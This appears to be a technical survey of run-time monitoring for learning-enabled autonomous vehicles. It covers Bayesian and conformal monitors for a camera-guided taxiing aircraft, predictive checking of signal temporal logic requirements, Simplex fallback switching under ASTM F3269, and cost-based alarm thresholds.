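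The share of warnings that are justified depends on how often the aircraft is outside the limit. Suppose it is outside in 10 of 1,000 cases. With the rates for overcast noon, the Bayesian network would catch almost all ten but also give 198 false warnings, so about 95% of its warnings would be false. With the rates for clear weather at 11:45 am, it would give only about 20 false warnings but miss two of the ten violations.

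The threshold could explain part of the higher specificity, because the Bayesian network withdraws the claim at a 30% probability of a violation, whereas the original system does so only when its best estimate is beyond 2 m. With a stricter limit, such as 1.5 m, the original system would also have caught more violations and given more needless warnings. But a different threshold can't explain the three morning results, because the Bayesian network improved both sensitivity and specificity in those cases.

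Broader training data for the Bayesian network could explain some of the difference at overcast noon. The paper states that the Bayesian networks were trained on data from the neural networks' training environments, but doesn't specify whether the data for both versions were pooled. If they were, the Bayesian network's training data included overcast afternoons, which were absent from the training data of the neural network it was checking.

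The perfect scores also need caution, because Asaadi and colleagues don't report how many test images or separate taxi runs each environment contained.

These tests check only whether the rule gave the right answer at a threshold of 0.3, not whether the probabilities are calibrated. In one scenario, the model gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within 2 m, and the aircraft was in the interval that the model rated most likely. One such case is compatible with a true rate of 95% or 75%. There are no separate results for the forecast, so its accuracy two seconds ahead is unknown.

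The 30% threshold is the level at which the aircraft reacts, so it can't be compared directly with a limit on how often the aircraft leaves the runway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses an illustrative limit for the same kind of aircraft of at most one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations. Run-time monitoring is also only one of the barriers in that design, along with backups for the controller and the perception system, redundancy and emergency braking.

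But the monitor's error rate affects how good the other barriers have to be. Suppose the aircraft would leave the runway in one of every 1,000 taxi operations if nothing intervened, and the target is one in a million. A monitor that misses 1% of these cases leaves ten per million, so the other barriers must stop nine of those ten. If it misses 20%, they must stop 199 out of 200. This is only a rough guide, because the 2020 results count individual moments, not whole departures from the runway.

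### A second model that needs assurance

The Bayesian network is also learned from data, so developers would need evidence that it works before they let it stop an aircraft. Its data come from the same simulator as the neural network's, and the two networks share a camera, so a dirty lens could mislead both at once.

Asaadi and colleagues reply that the Bayesian network is simple enough to inspect and verify formally. They also propose applying their own method to it, using its sensitivity and specificity as assurance measures. Their reply is reasonable for the 162-row table, but 280 decision trees that classify images by their pixels are much harder to inspect. Asaadi and colleagues leave the reliability of the software that runs the model to later work.

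Asaadi and colleagues address why the aircraft shouldn't steer by the Bayesian network if it judges position better than the neural network. They say they did not compare the two as components. The neural network gives the controller a precise distance, while the Bayesian network models the whole system and outputs probabilities for a few broad intervals. They don't report how much of the Bayesian network's success comes from the decision trees rather than the motion table or the outlier flag. If most of it comes from the trees, a second, independently trained image network might do just as well.

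The model's structure also depends on assumptions about which variables affect one another. Software can learn the structure from data, but with limited data several structures may fit equally well. Asaadi and colleagues therefore used their knowledge of the aircraft to choose the structure, and they judge that their assumptions were not strong enough to hurt performance.

Errors that persist from image to image could make such a model overconfident. Suppose the aircraft is outside the limit, the model starts with even odds, and glare makes each image favor "inside" by four to one. If the aircraft doesn't move sideways and the model treats the images as independent evidence, the probability of being inside rises to 80% after one image, 94% after two and 98% after three. The motion table weakens this effect by spreading out the probability at each step, but doesn't remove it.

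Asaadi and colleagues call themselves "cautiously optimistic" about the model and acknowledge that their validation is not exhaustive. They had trouble getting enough useful data and had no access to the images their partners had used to train the neural networks. The simulations cover taxiing at constant speed, in clear or overcast weather, between 7:30 am and 2 pm. In Denney and Pai's much more demanding example, an aircraft taxis at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk in low visibility.

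### Trials on real aircraft

Asaadi and colleagues took the measure beyond their own simulations by installing a display of it in their partners' system to inform the crew of safety observers. In 2023, Denney and colleagues presented a version of the display that shows the forecast position, the probability of exceeding the limit, the outlier warning and the chosen action. Their examples include shadows, an obscured centerline and a runway intersection with no centerline, but they give no error rates.

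No published trial appears to report how often the measure was right on a real runway. DARPA's account of the 2020 taxi demonstration doesn't evaluate this measure.

Later research on this task uses other methods, often still in simulation. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), for example, replaces the aircraft with a small wheeled robot on a simulated taxiway and applies conformal prediction to the perception network's outputs. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann extend a statistical analysis framework to help such a system meet EASA's assurance objectives.

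Tests of automated taxiing on real aircraft have also continued. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* describes demonstrations of machine-learning systems for taxiing and runway safety, including one on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. The demonstrations were meant to help Boeing and EASA work out requirements for safety-related AI. Boeing (2025) separately reports on taxi tests with digital instructions. Its engineers then analyzed the data and footage to check whether the technology had worked as designed.

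## Predicting violations of a safety requirement

The two-second forecast for the taxiing aircraft depends on a table of how that one aircraft moves. A more general kind of monitor learns from recorded runs to predict a vehicle's path, then checks the predicted path against a formal requirement. Held-out runs are used to bound the check's error. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) call this predictive monitoring in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*. It aims to warn early enough for a countermeasure, such as switching to a fail-safe mode.

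Verifying a system before deployment doesn't replace predicting violations at run time. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* that even if engineers certify a system as safe with a probability of 0.99, the current run can still be among the 1% that are unsafe.

### Requirements with a margin

Engineers write these requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. "Stay at least 2 m from obstacles for the next 10 seconds" becomes:

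G[0,10] (d ≥ 2)

Here *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle in meters. G ("globally") means that the condition must hold at every moment in the interval, and F ("eventually") means that it must hold at least once in the interval.

STL also assigns each trajectory a robustness value, the margin by which the trajectory meets the requirement. In this example, the margin at a single moment is *d* − 2. "Globally" takes the smallest margin in the interval and "eventually" the largest. For combined requirements, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. A negative robustness value means the trajectory violates the requirement.

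Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 m from an obstacle, and its distances at four successive moments are 5.0, 3.6, 3.2 and 4.1 m. The margins are 3.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 2.1 m, so the robustness, which is the smallest margin, is 1.2 m. If a requirement combines distances with angles or speeds, engineers have to scale them first, because 1.2 m and 3° can't be compared directly.

The margin can also be a distance between image embeddings. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the embedding of each camera image with embeddings of reference images. In the paper's example, the images must keep showing that a robot has not grasped an object, which means their embeddings must stay within 0.409 of the references. Four successive images are at distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427.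 The last exceeds the limit, so the robustness is −0.019 and the monitor raises an alert. This monitor checks only images that the camera has already taken.

### A guaranteed minimum margin

A forecast needs a predicted trajectory, and the prediction may be wrong. The direct method of Lindemann and colleagues corrects for this with conformal prediction:

1. Engineers record complete trajectories and use some of them to train a predictor, such as a recurrent neural network, that continues a trajectory from its beginning.
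2. They run the predictor on each remaining trajectory, always from the same point in time, and subtract the true robustness from the predicted robustness. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. They sort these errors. With *k* calibration trajectories and an allowed error rate δ, they take the *p*th smallest, where *p* is (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. In operation, the monitor subtracts this error from the predicted robustness.

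With 99 trajectories and an allowed error rate of 5%, *p* is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 m and the predicted margin is 1.2 m, the true margin is at least 0.4 m with a probability of at least 95%. If the predicted margin is only 0.5 m, the guaranteed minimum is −0.3 m, and the monitor can't confirm that the robot will meet the requirement, although a violation may still be unlikely.

The method requires whole trajectories to be exchangeable, not single moments, so successive moments in one run can be similar. But the 95% is an average over all runs and applies to a single forecast. If the monitor makes a new forecast every tenth of a second, more than 5% of runs may contain at least one wrong bound.

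### Calibrating positions or margins

Lindemann and colleagues also propose an indirect method. It bounds the error in the predicted state, such as the robot's position, at each future moment, then finds the lowest possible robustness of any path within those bounds.

The direct method usually gives the tighter bound because the indirect method treats every position error as a move straight toward the obstacle, although many errors go sideways or away from it. The indirect method also needs all its position bounds to hold at once. A simple way to ensure this is to divide the allowed probability of error among the moments. With ten moments, each gets 0.5%, and *p* becomes 100. There are only 99 calibration errors, so no finite bound exists. Engineers would need at least 199 trajectories to get one.

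The indirect method has the advantage that it can identify which part of a requirement is at risk. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls the direct version "accurate" and the indirect one "interpretable".

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) measured a similar difference for monitors that receive only images. Their requirements cover the last few time steps, so the monitors estimate whether a requirement has held so far and don't forecast whether it will hold. In the first test, a simulated robot crosses a junction with three pedestrians while a network estimates the robot's clearances from small overhead images. The researchers used 5,000 runs for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500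 for testing, with an allowed error rate of 10%. The table shows how much each method subtracts from the estimated margin for the requirement "the front has stayed clear".

| Steps covered | Each step calibrated, error rate divided among steps | Each step estimated, worst error calibrated | Whole requirement calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3.76 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
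| 17 | 6.68 | 2.25 | 0.56 |

Over five steps, almost all of the loss comes from dividing the error rate. Calibrating the worst error across the steps avoids this. But a large error is more likely over 17 steps, so calibrating the whole requirement is four times tighter there. Over two steps, calibrating the whole requirement is slightly looser, because the current clearance is easier for the network to learn than a minimum over time.

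The direct approach normally ties a monitor to one requirement. To avoid this, Hoxha and colleagues train the network to output 70 building blocks, the lowest and highest values of seven quantities over each of five periods. An operator can join these with "and" and "or" to form new requirements without retraining. The software then uses stored calibration errors to recalculate the amount to subtract.

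### When violations are rare

The second test used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 50,000 scenes for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. The images were bird's-eye views drawn from the data, not photographs. Both new monitors met the 90% target for every requirement.

That target has a serious weakness, because a monitor can meet it while missing many violations. One requirement held in 96% of time steps. The monitor that calibrates whole requirements confirmed it in 85% of steps, but these included 31.9% of the steps in which the requirement was broken. Because violations made up only 4% of all steps, these misses added just 1.3 percentage points to the overall error rate. Similarly, if a robot violates a requirement by coming within 2 m of an obstacle on 3% of its runs, a monitor with an allowed error rate of 5% can miss every violation and still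 meet its guarantee.

A stricter calibration, which covers all steps of a run at once, produced no false confirmations in the test, but it reduced the share of steps the monitor could confirm from 85% to 52%.

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) instead calibrate only on unsafe runs, so their guarantee limits the share of unsafe flights that get no warning in time. They consider a test flight of an aircraft whose exact response is still unknown. The pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight becomes unsafe when the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor must warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before that.

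The researchers simulated flights with random aircraft parameters until they had 50 unsafe ones. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three readings. The monitor compares the predicted state with the nearest safe and unsafe examples. Calibration determines how close the predicted state must be to the unsafe examples to trigger an alarm.

They repeated this with ten training sets and tested the monitors on 500 simulated flights. The measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms than versions without the prediction step. A simpler monitor that predicts the sideways acceleration and compares it with its limit did at least as well on false alarms. Feldman and colleagues argue that their method would also work for requirements without such a simple formula, such as one checked by structural analysis.

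With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate this method can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a monitor that always sounds the alarm would satisfy it. The warning time is also very short compared with the three seconds Pai allowed for a pilot to react.

### Several possible futures

A car approaching a junction might turn left, turn right or go straight. If only the right turn is illegal, the possible robustness values fall into separate groups, and a single interval covering them all gives little information about any one maneuver.

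*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that calculates one interval per maneuver. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, generates many possible trajectories from the current state. A classifier sorts them by maneuver, and the monitor calibrates an interval for each group. The researchers trained the model on 3,000 trajectories, then used 600 starting states for calibration and 200 for testing, with 300 trajectories from each state. Each interval was meant to contain 90% of the true values.

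| Requirement | Width of single interval | Combined width of separate intervals | Coverage for each maneuver or route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't turn right | 15.37 | 7.42 | 99.7%, 95.3%, 96.0% |
| Keep away from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 93.9%, 86.6%, 89.4% |
| Both, and keep away from a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 97.3%, 92.6%, 95.6% |
| Avoid obstacles in a room | 1.09 | Infinite | 86.2%, 90.1%, 90.3%, 88.0% |

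Separate intervals help when the maneuvers lead to clearly different outcomes. For the distance from another car, they made the result 18% wider. According to the article, the intervals always reach the desired coverage, but four of the 13 coverage figures are between 86% and 90%. In the room, the robot rarely took two of the four routes, so the monitor sometimes had too few examples to give a finite interval for them.

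A pedestrian who steps into view changes both the requirement and the distribution of outcomes. The monitor then recalibrates with simulated pedestrian movements from another generative model, so its guarantee holds only if real pedestrians move as that model predicts.

### Allowing for a limited shift

Calibration trajectories often come from a simulator, and a real vehicle will move somewhat differently. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) adapts the direct and indirect methods to this difference. Engineers must supply an upper limit on the statistical distance between the simulated and real trajectories.

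One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If it is at most 2%, an error bound that holds for 97% of simulated runs must hold for at least 95% of real ones. The engineers therefore add the shift to the required confidence and use a larger calibration error as the bound. The table continues the example with invented errors for 99 trajectories and a predicted margin of 1.2 m.

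| Largest possible shift | Calibration error to use | Size of that error | Guaranteed margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95th smallest | 0.8 m | 0.4 m |
| 2% | 97th smallest | 1.0 m | 0.2 m |
| 4% | 99th smallest | 1.5 m | −0.3 m |
| 5% or more | None is large enough | Unlimited | None |

More calibration data would not change the last row, because once the possible shift is as large as the allowed error rate, the shift alone could cause all the permitted errors.

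The limit is hard to determine. Zhao and colleagues, who extend the method to drone swarms, acknowledge that engineers often don't know it exactly and may have to treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more or less cautious. The distance between whole trajectories can also be misleadingly large. If a real robot always drives 1 cm to the left of a very repeatable simulated one, total variation can be close to 100% even though the prediction errors hardly change. The guarantee depends only on the shift in those errors, but engineers need real trajectories to measure that shift, and if they had enough, they could calibrate on those directly.

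Weighted conformal prediction is an alternative when a small set of real trajectories is available. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whole trajectories, but to learn STL requirements from data rather than to monitor a vehicle.

### Learned Markov models

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn a hidden Markov model, whereas conformal monitors don't need a model of why a vehicle moves as it does. The hidden Markov model consists of a list of possible states, the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The monitor uses the readings so far to calculate the risk of a violation within a set number of steps.

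Simulations give only rough estimates of the transition probabilities, so the model stores a range for each one. The monitor reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. Suppose an aircraft is about to land, and the readings make it 80% likely that a ground vehicle is waiting and 20% likely that it is crossing. The chance that it will be on the runway at touchdown is 5% to 15% if it is waiting and 60% to 80% if it is crossing (all invented numbers). The reported risk is:

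0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 80% = 28%

A model that used the middle of each range would give 22%. In the full calculation, the ranges also affect the 80% and the 20%.

The probability ranges start almost as wide as 0 to 1 and narrow as the software counts transitions in simulated runs. The software runs extra simulations for sequences of readings where the highest and lowest possible risks are still far apart. If the model has the right states and the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the reported risk is never below the best possible estimate from the same readings.

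In a test with two robots, a learned model with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the model with probability ranges almost always overestimated it. The model with ranges was also more accurate than a regression monitor and a conformal monitor. That comparison favors the Markov approach, because the simulated systems were Markov models and the researchers attribute the conformal monitor's poor results to its design for systems without randomness.

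Unlike the conformal guarantee, the Markov model's risk estimate applies to the current run. But the engineers have to know which states matter. When the researchers hid some variables from the learner in a board-game test, the monitor with ranges sometimes underestimated the risk. The number of states is another obstacle. In a landing scenario with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the best possible ones, and a version with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. For one of the smaller robot scenarios, an estimate took 20 ms with ranges and about 2 ms with single probabilities.

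### When the controller reacts to the monitor

A warning is useful only if the vehicle or its pilot responds, but the response changes the trajectory. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), for example, a negative worst-case margin triggers a safety override. If the calibration runs contain no overrides, they are not exchangeable with operational runs.

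Suppose the robot now brakes hard on 10% of its runs, and its predictor was never trained on hard braking. If the error bound fails on 40% of those runs and 5% of the others, the overall error rate is 8.5% instead of 5%.

The shift-tolerant method can cover this case if interventions are rare. Until the monitor intervenes, the vehicle behaves as it did during calibration, so the two sets of runs can differ only where an intervention occurs. If the monitor intervenes in 2% of runs, the total variation distance is at most 2%, and the engineers can use the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th. But the larger error makes the monitor intervene more often, so they have to measure the intervention rate again with the new setting.

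Current monitors would probably intervene too often for this to work. In the Waymo test, the monitor failed to confirm the requirement in 15% of steps. If each of those steps had triggered an override, at least 15% of runs would have included one, exceeding the allowed error rate of 10%.

Interventions also distort the records. If the robot brakes after a warning and stays 3 m from the obstacle, the log contains a predicted violation that never happened. A predictor retrained on such logs may learn that heading straight for an obstacle is usually safe, and the monitor would then stop giving the warnings that made the robot brake.

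Engineers can avoid the mismatch by recording new calibration runs with the monitor and its response switched on. These runs apply only to the settings used to record them, so a new alarm threshold or braking rule requires new runs. A human response is harder to reproduce. Feldman and colleagues simulated a pilot who makes the same rudder movements whatever the aircraft does, and they leave reactive pilots for later work.

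## Deciding when to switch to a fallback

The usual design for acting on a forecast violation combines the learned component with a monitor, a simpler fallback that engineers can verify, and a switch. The learned component stays in control until the monitor's output crosses a threshold. The switch then transfers control to the fallback, which for the taxiing aircraft may do little more than apply the brakes.

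### Simplicity to control complexity

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces this design to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998 and Lui Sha discussed for aerospace in 2001. Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove it correct. They let a faster, unverified program sort the list first. A small verified module stops that program from adding, deleting or changing items, and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort does the job, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

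Steering commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha instead checks the state the command would lead to. If the fallback could still recover from that state, the command goes through. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose complex main flight controller should stay within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

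The switch has to act before a violation, while the fallback can still prevent it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from there on. For a car that brakes at a constant rate *a*, the highest recoverable speed at distance *d* from the wall is √(2*ad*). With a deceleration of 6 m/s² and 20 m of space, that is 15.5 m/s.

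The monitor checks the state only at intervals, so engineers leave a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable region by the most the state can change in one time step. An aircraft that drifts sideways at 1.7 m/s and takes ten images per second moves 17 cm between images, so its margin would have to be at least that wide.

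### What ASTM F3269 asks for

Aerospace engineers call this approach run-time assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural network controllers directly. The main standard is ASTM International's F3269. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, as active and the 2017 edition as historical.

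The standard, written mainly for unmanned aircraft, uses two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, such as 2 m from the centerline, and if it does, the whole system has failed. Crossing the inner limit, which might be 1.5 m, triggers the fallback. The fallback may then bring the aircraft back inside the inner limit, so that the network can resume, or hold it safely between the two.

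Designers must also determine the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect a problem and at least one fallback can deal with it. If the monitors work everywhere on the airfield but engineers have verified the brakes only on dry pavement, the coverage is dry pavement, and the standard forbids using the system elsewhere. Designers must also quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery and make sure switching doesn't cause harmful jolts.

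The standard recommends but does not require an acceptable false-alarm rate and the prevention of frequent switching. It gives no numerical threshold or false-alarm rate, so each designer has to derive them.

### Collins Aerospace's monitors

Collins Aerospace based its system for the taxiing aircraft on the 2017 edition. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate cross-track error without the neural network:

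- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's movements from the GPS velocity signal.
- The computer vision monitor finds the centerline with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor adds up movements from measured accelerations.

A monitor selector uses one monitor at a time instead of averaging their outputs. It normally uses GPS and switches to computer vision if GPS is unavailable or has the larger estimated error. Computer vision also corrects the position from which the GPS monitor counts. If both are unavailable, the selector uses the inertial monitor, which starts from the best earlier estimate. A contingency manager then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, depending on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to a stop. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, and its result helps the system recover from a temporary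 SLOW or HALT.

Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that both meet their specifications. Its engineers also used the AGREE tool to check contracts between components, which state what each component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. These proofs don't establish that the monitors' error estimates are right. If the vision monitor locks on to a crack in the pavement and reports a small error, even a verified selector may choose the vision estimate over a better GPS estimate.

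For the demonstration, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and run at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. According to the abstract of Cofer's talk, the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the network. The slides show individual runs without counting missed violations or unnecessary stops, so they establish that the parts work together but not how reliably.

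### A threshold from costs

Let *p* be the probability of a violation if the aircraft continues, *V* the cost of a violation and *S* the cost of stopping. Suppose first that stopping always prevents the violation. Continuing has an expected cost of *pV* and stopping costs *S*, so the aircraft should stop when:

p > S / V

Asaadi and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.3 by engineering judgment. By the formula, setting *S*/*V* to 0.3 implies that a violation is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as bad as a needless stop. That ratio may be reasonable for drifting 2 m from the centerline on a wide runway, but it would be far too low for an accident. If a violation were 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold would be 0.001.

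Their model may be too coarse for such a threshold. In the earlier example of its motion table, the prior counts as one observation for each of nine intervals, so a row with 230 real observations gives every interval a probability of at least 1/239. Two of the intervals lie beyond 2 m, so the forecast probability of being beyond 2 m can never fall below about 0.8% with such rows, and the aircraft would never move.

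A fallback can also fail. If it fails to prevent a share *f* of the violations, stopping costs *S* + *pfV*, and the condition becomes:

p > S / (V × (1 − f))

| Violations the fallback fails to prevent | Threshold when *S*/*V* is 0.3 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% or more | Stopping is never worthwhile |

So a less reliable fallback calls for a higher threshold. Stopping can also cause accidents, for example if another aircraft is about to land on the same runway. If *S*/*V* is 0.1%, even one equally costly accident per 1,000 stops doubles the expected cost of stopping and raises the threshold to 0.2%.

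Adding a third option, slowing down, changes the result again. Suppose a stop is 0.3 times as bad as a violation and always works, while slowing down is 0.05 times as bad and prevents 60% of violations (invented numbers). Slowing down then has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 8.3% and 62.5%. The threshold for a full stop more than doubles, from 30% to 62.5%, because the aircraft has a less drastic response available. Collins also justifies its SLOW command by noting that a slower aircraft needs less distance to stop and has more time to obtain better estimates.

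### Fitting the response into the warning

These formulas assume that the system can detect the problem, switch to the fallback and complete the maneuver within the warning time, which is two seconds in the forecast for the taxiing aircraft. The table assumes ten images per second, an alarm after three high readings in a row, 0.1 seconds for the switch and the deceleration of 6 m/s² from Pai's analysis.

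| Step | At 5 m/s | At 15.4 m/s (30 knots) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three high readings | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Switching | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Braking to a stop | 0.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Total | 1.2 s | 3.0 s |

At 30 knots, the response takes a second too long. But this calculation is stricter than necessary for braking, because an aircraft takes longer to reach the limit if it is slowing down. At 30 knots it would travel 31 m in two seconds, and it needs 20 m to brake. If it stays on the same path while braking, the remaining 11 m leave about 0.7 seconds for detection and switching, which is enough for six readings.

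The monitor's computing time comes out of the same 0.7 seconds. DARPA's target of 10% monitoring overhead limits the computing load but not this delay.

Even when a warning comes well ahead of the danger, the switch can wait, because a later decision can use more evidence. To avoid interfering with missions, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters takes over only after a pilot would normally have reacted. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

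### False alarms over thousands of images

A false-alarm rate that looks small for one image can be unacceptable for a whole trip. If each of *N* images independently has a probability *q* of causing a false alarm, the probability of at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Ten minutes of taxiing produces 6,000 images. With *q* at 0.1%, a false alarm is almost certain.

Engineers can smooth the output by requiring several high readings in a row. This works very well if the readings are independent, but false readings tend to cluster, as missed detections of a No Entry sign do. In the last column below, 0.1% of images still give a false high reading, but each false reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another.

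| Alarm rule | False alarm in ten minutes, independent readings | False alarm in ten minutes, clustered readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One high reading | 99.8% | 45% |
| Three in a row | 0.0006% | 39% |

When high readings cluster, waiting for three in a row hardly helps. To bring the probability of a false alarm below 1%, the monitor would have to wait for 40 in a row, which takes four seconds, twice the total warning time. At 30 knots, the aircraft can wait for only six, and about 30% of ten-minute trips would still include a false alarm. A second monitor that glare doesn't affect, such as GPS, would probably help more than further smoothing.

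### Returning control to the network

Returning control to the network requires a separate rule, because the fallback changes the quantity that triggered the switch. Once the brakes have stopped an aircraft, it is no longer about to cross the limit. If the same threshold were used to switch back, the network would take over, the aircraft would drift again, and the brakes would come back on.

Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the fallback stays in control until a specified release condition holds. For example, if the alarm threshold is a 30% probability of a violation, the fallback might stay in control until that probability has been below 10% for five seconds. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) bases the waiting period on dwell time, the minimum time a system needs to settle under one controller before it switches to another. Without a waiting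 period, rapid switching can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

Waiting is less informative when the aircraft is stationary because its camera keeps taking nearly the same picture, so 50 low readings may be little better evidence than one. Conversely, if glare caused the stop and the image still looks unfamiliar, the aircraft stays where it is until the light changes or someone moves it.

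Blending the two controllers can also avoid abrupt changes. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) uses a weighted combination of their commands instead of choosing one. But neither controller produced the blended command, so a proof about the fallback alone doesn't cover it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that blending designs are difficult to certify formally.

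### Moving the burden of proof

With a fallback, the claim that the aircraft stays within 2 m depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, rather than on the network's accuracy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat this part of the verification when the main controller changes. Developers could therefore retrain the network every month without restarting the safety argument.

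In return, the monitor, the switch and the fallback have to meet a higher standard. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that all three need the development assurance level that the network's function would require, for example level A. This helps only if they are easier to verify than the network, and Cofer's slides list the possibility that they are not as a potential problem.

Deciding when to switch to a fallback is a particular problem for perception. The guarantee that Hobbs and colleagues describe holds for any main controller, provided the monitor knows the vehicle's state. A system with a learned controller can meet this condition if conventional sensors reliably measure the vehicle's position. But the taxiing network is itself the position sensor, so the monitor needs another source of position data. Collins uses GPS, inertial measurements and conventional vision. The Bayesian network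 of Asaadi and colleagues uses the same camera as the taxiing network, so it can support the claim only as far as its measured miss rate allows.

The network's quality still matters because, with the same protection, a network that causes ten times as many dangerous situations also causes ten times as many violations. ASTM therefore warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for designing the main function well.

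### Tasks without a safe fallback

An aircraft can stop while taxiing but not in flight. Some tasks may have no simple action that is safe from every state, and in that case a monitor can only warn that an accident is coming.

A safe fallback doesn't have to be a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that fixed-wing aircraft can circle in a safe area and spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. This gains time, but an aircraft has limited fuel and must eventually land. If the camera network is the only means of finding the runway, the aircraft will still have to rely on it then.

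Designers can also use several fallbacks. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learning autopilot with an automatic fallback first and a human pilot second. In the drone flight tests reported by Ancel (2024), either software or a pilot can trigger the contingency action. But a human needs more warning than software. Pai allows a pilot three seconds to react, which is longer than the two-second forecast.

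For an unmanned aircraft, the last resort can be to give up the aircraft. The German Aerospace Center's cargo project ALAADy ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it can't reach a populated area. This protects people on the ground but isn't an option with passengers on board.

If none of these works, the coverage rule in F3269 excludes the operation. For example, a camera-guided landing could continue only while the aircraft is still high enough to climb away safely, unless another verified system can complete the touchdown.

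## Updating the assurance case during operation

A fallback can protect an aircraft when an assumption fails, but it doesn't correct the assurance case that contains the assumption. If the brakes stop the aircraft ten times in a month because rain hides the centerline, the assurance case may still include the claim that the markings are almost always visible. A dynamic assurance case links such claims to operational data, so that engineers and onboard software can tell which ones the data no longer support.

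### Attaching measures to claims

Engineers often draw assurance cases in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which connects a main claim to smaller claims and then to evidence, and records the assumptions. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, give the example of a heating system. The main claim is that the system's software is safe, and the smaller claims are that the control function is safe, that the monitoring function is safe, and that the two are independent. Simulation results support the first of these smaller claims, test results support the second, and a formal proof supports the third.

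The table shows part of a possible argument that the taxiing aircraft stays within 2 m of the centerline.

| Claim | Evidence before deployment | Assumption | Data from operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network's error stays below 0.5 m | Tests on held-out images | The runway looks like those in the tests | Predicted error and novelty alarms for each image |
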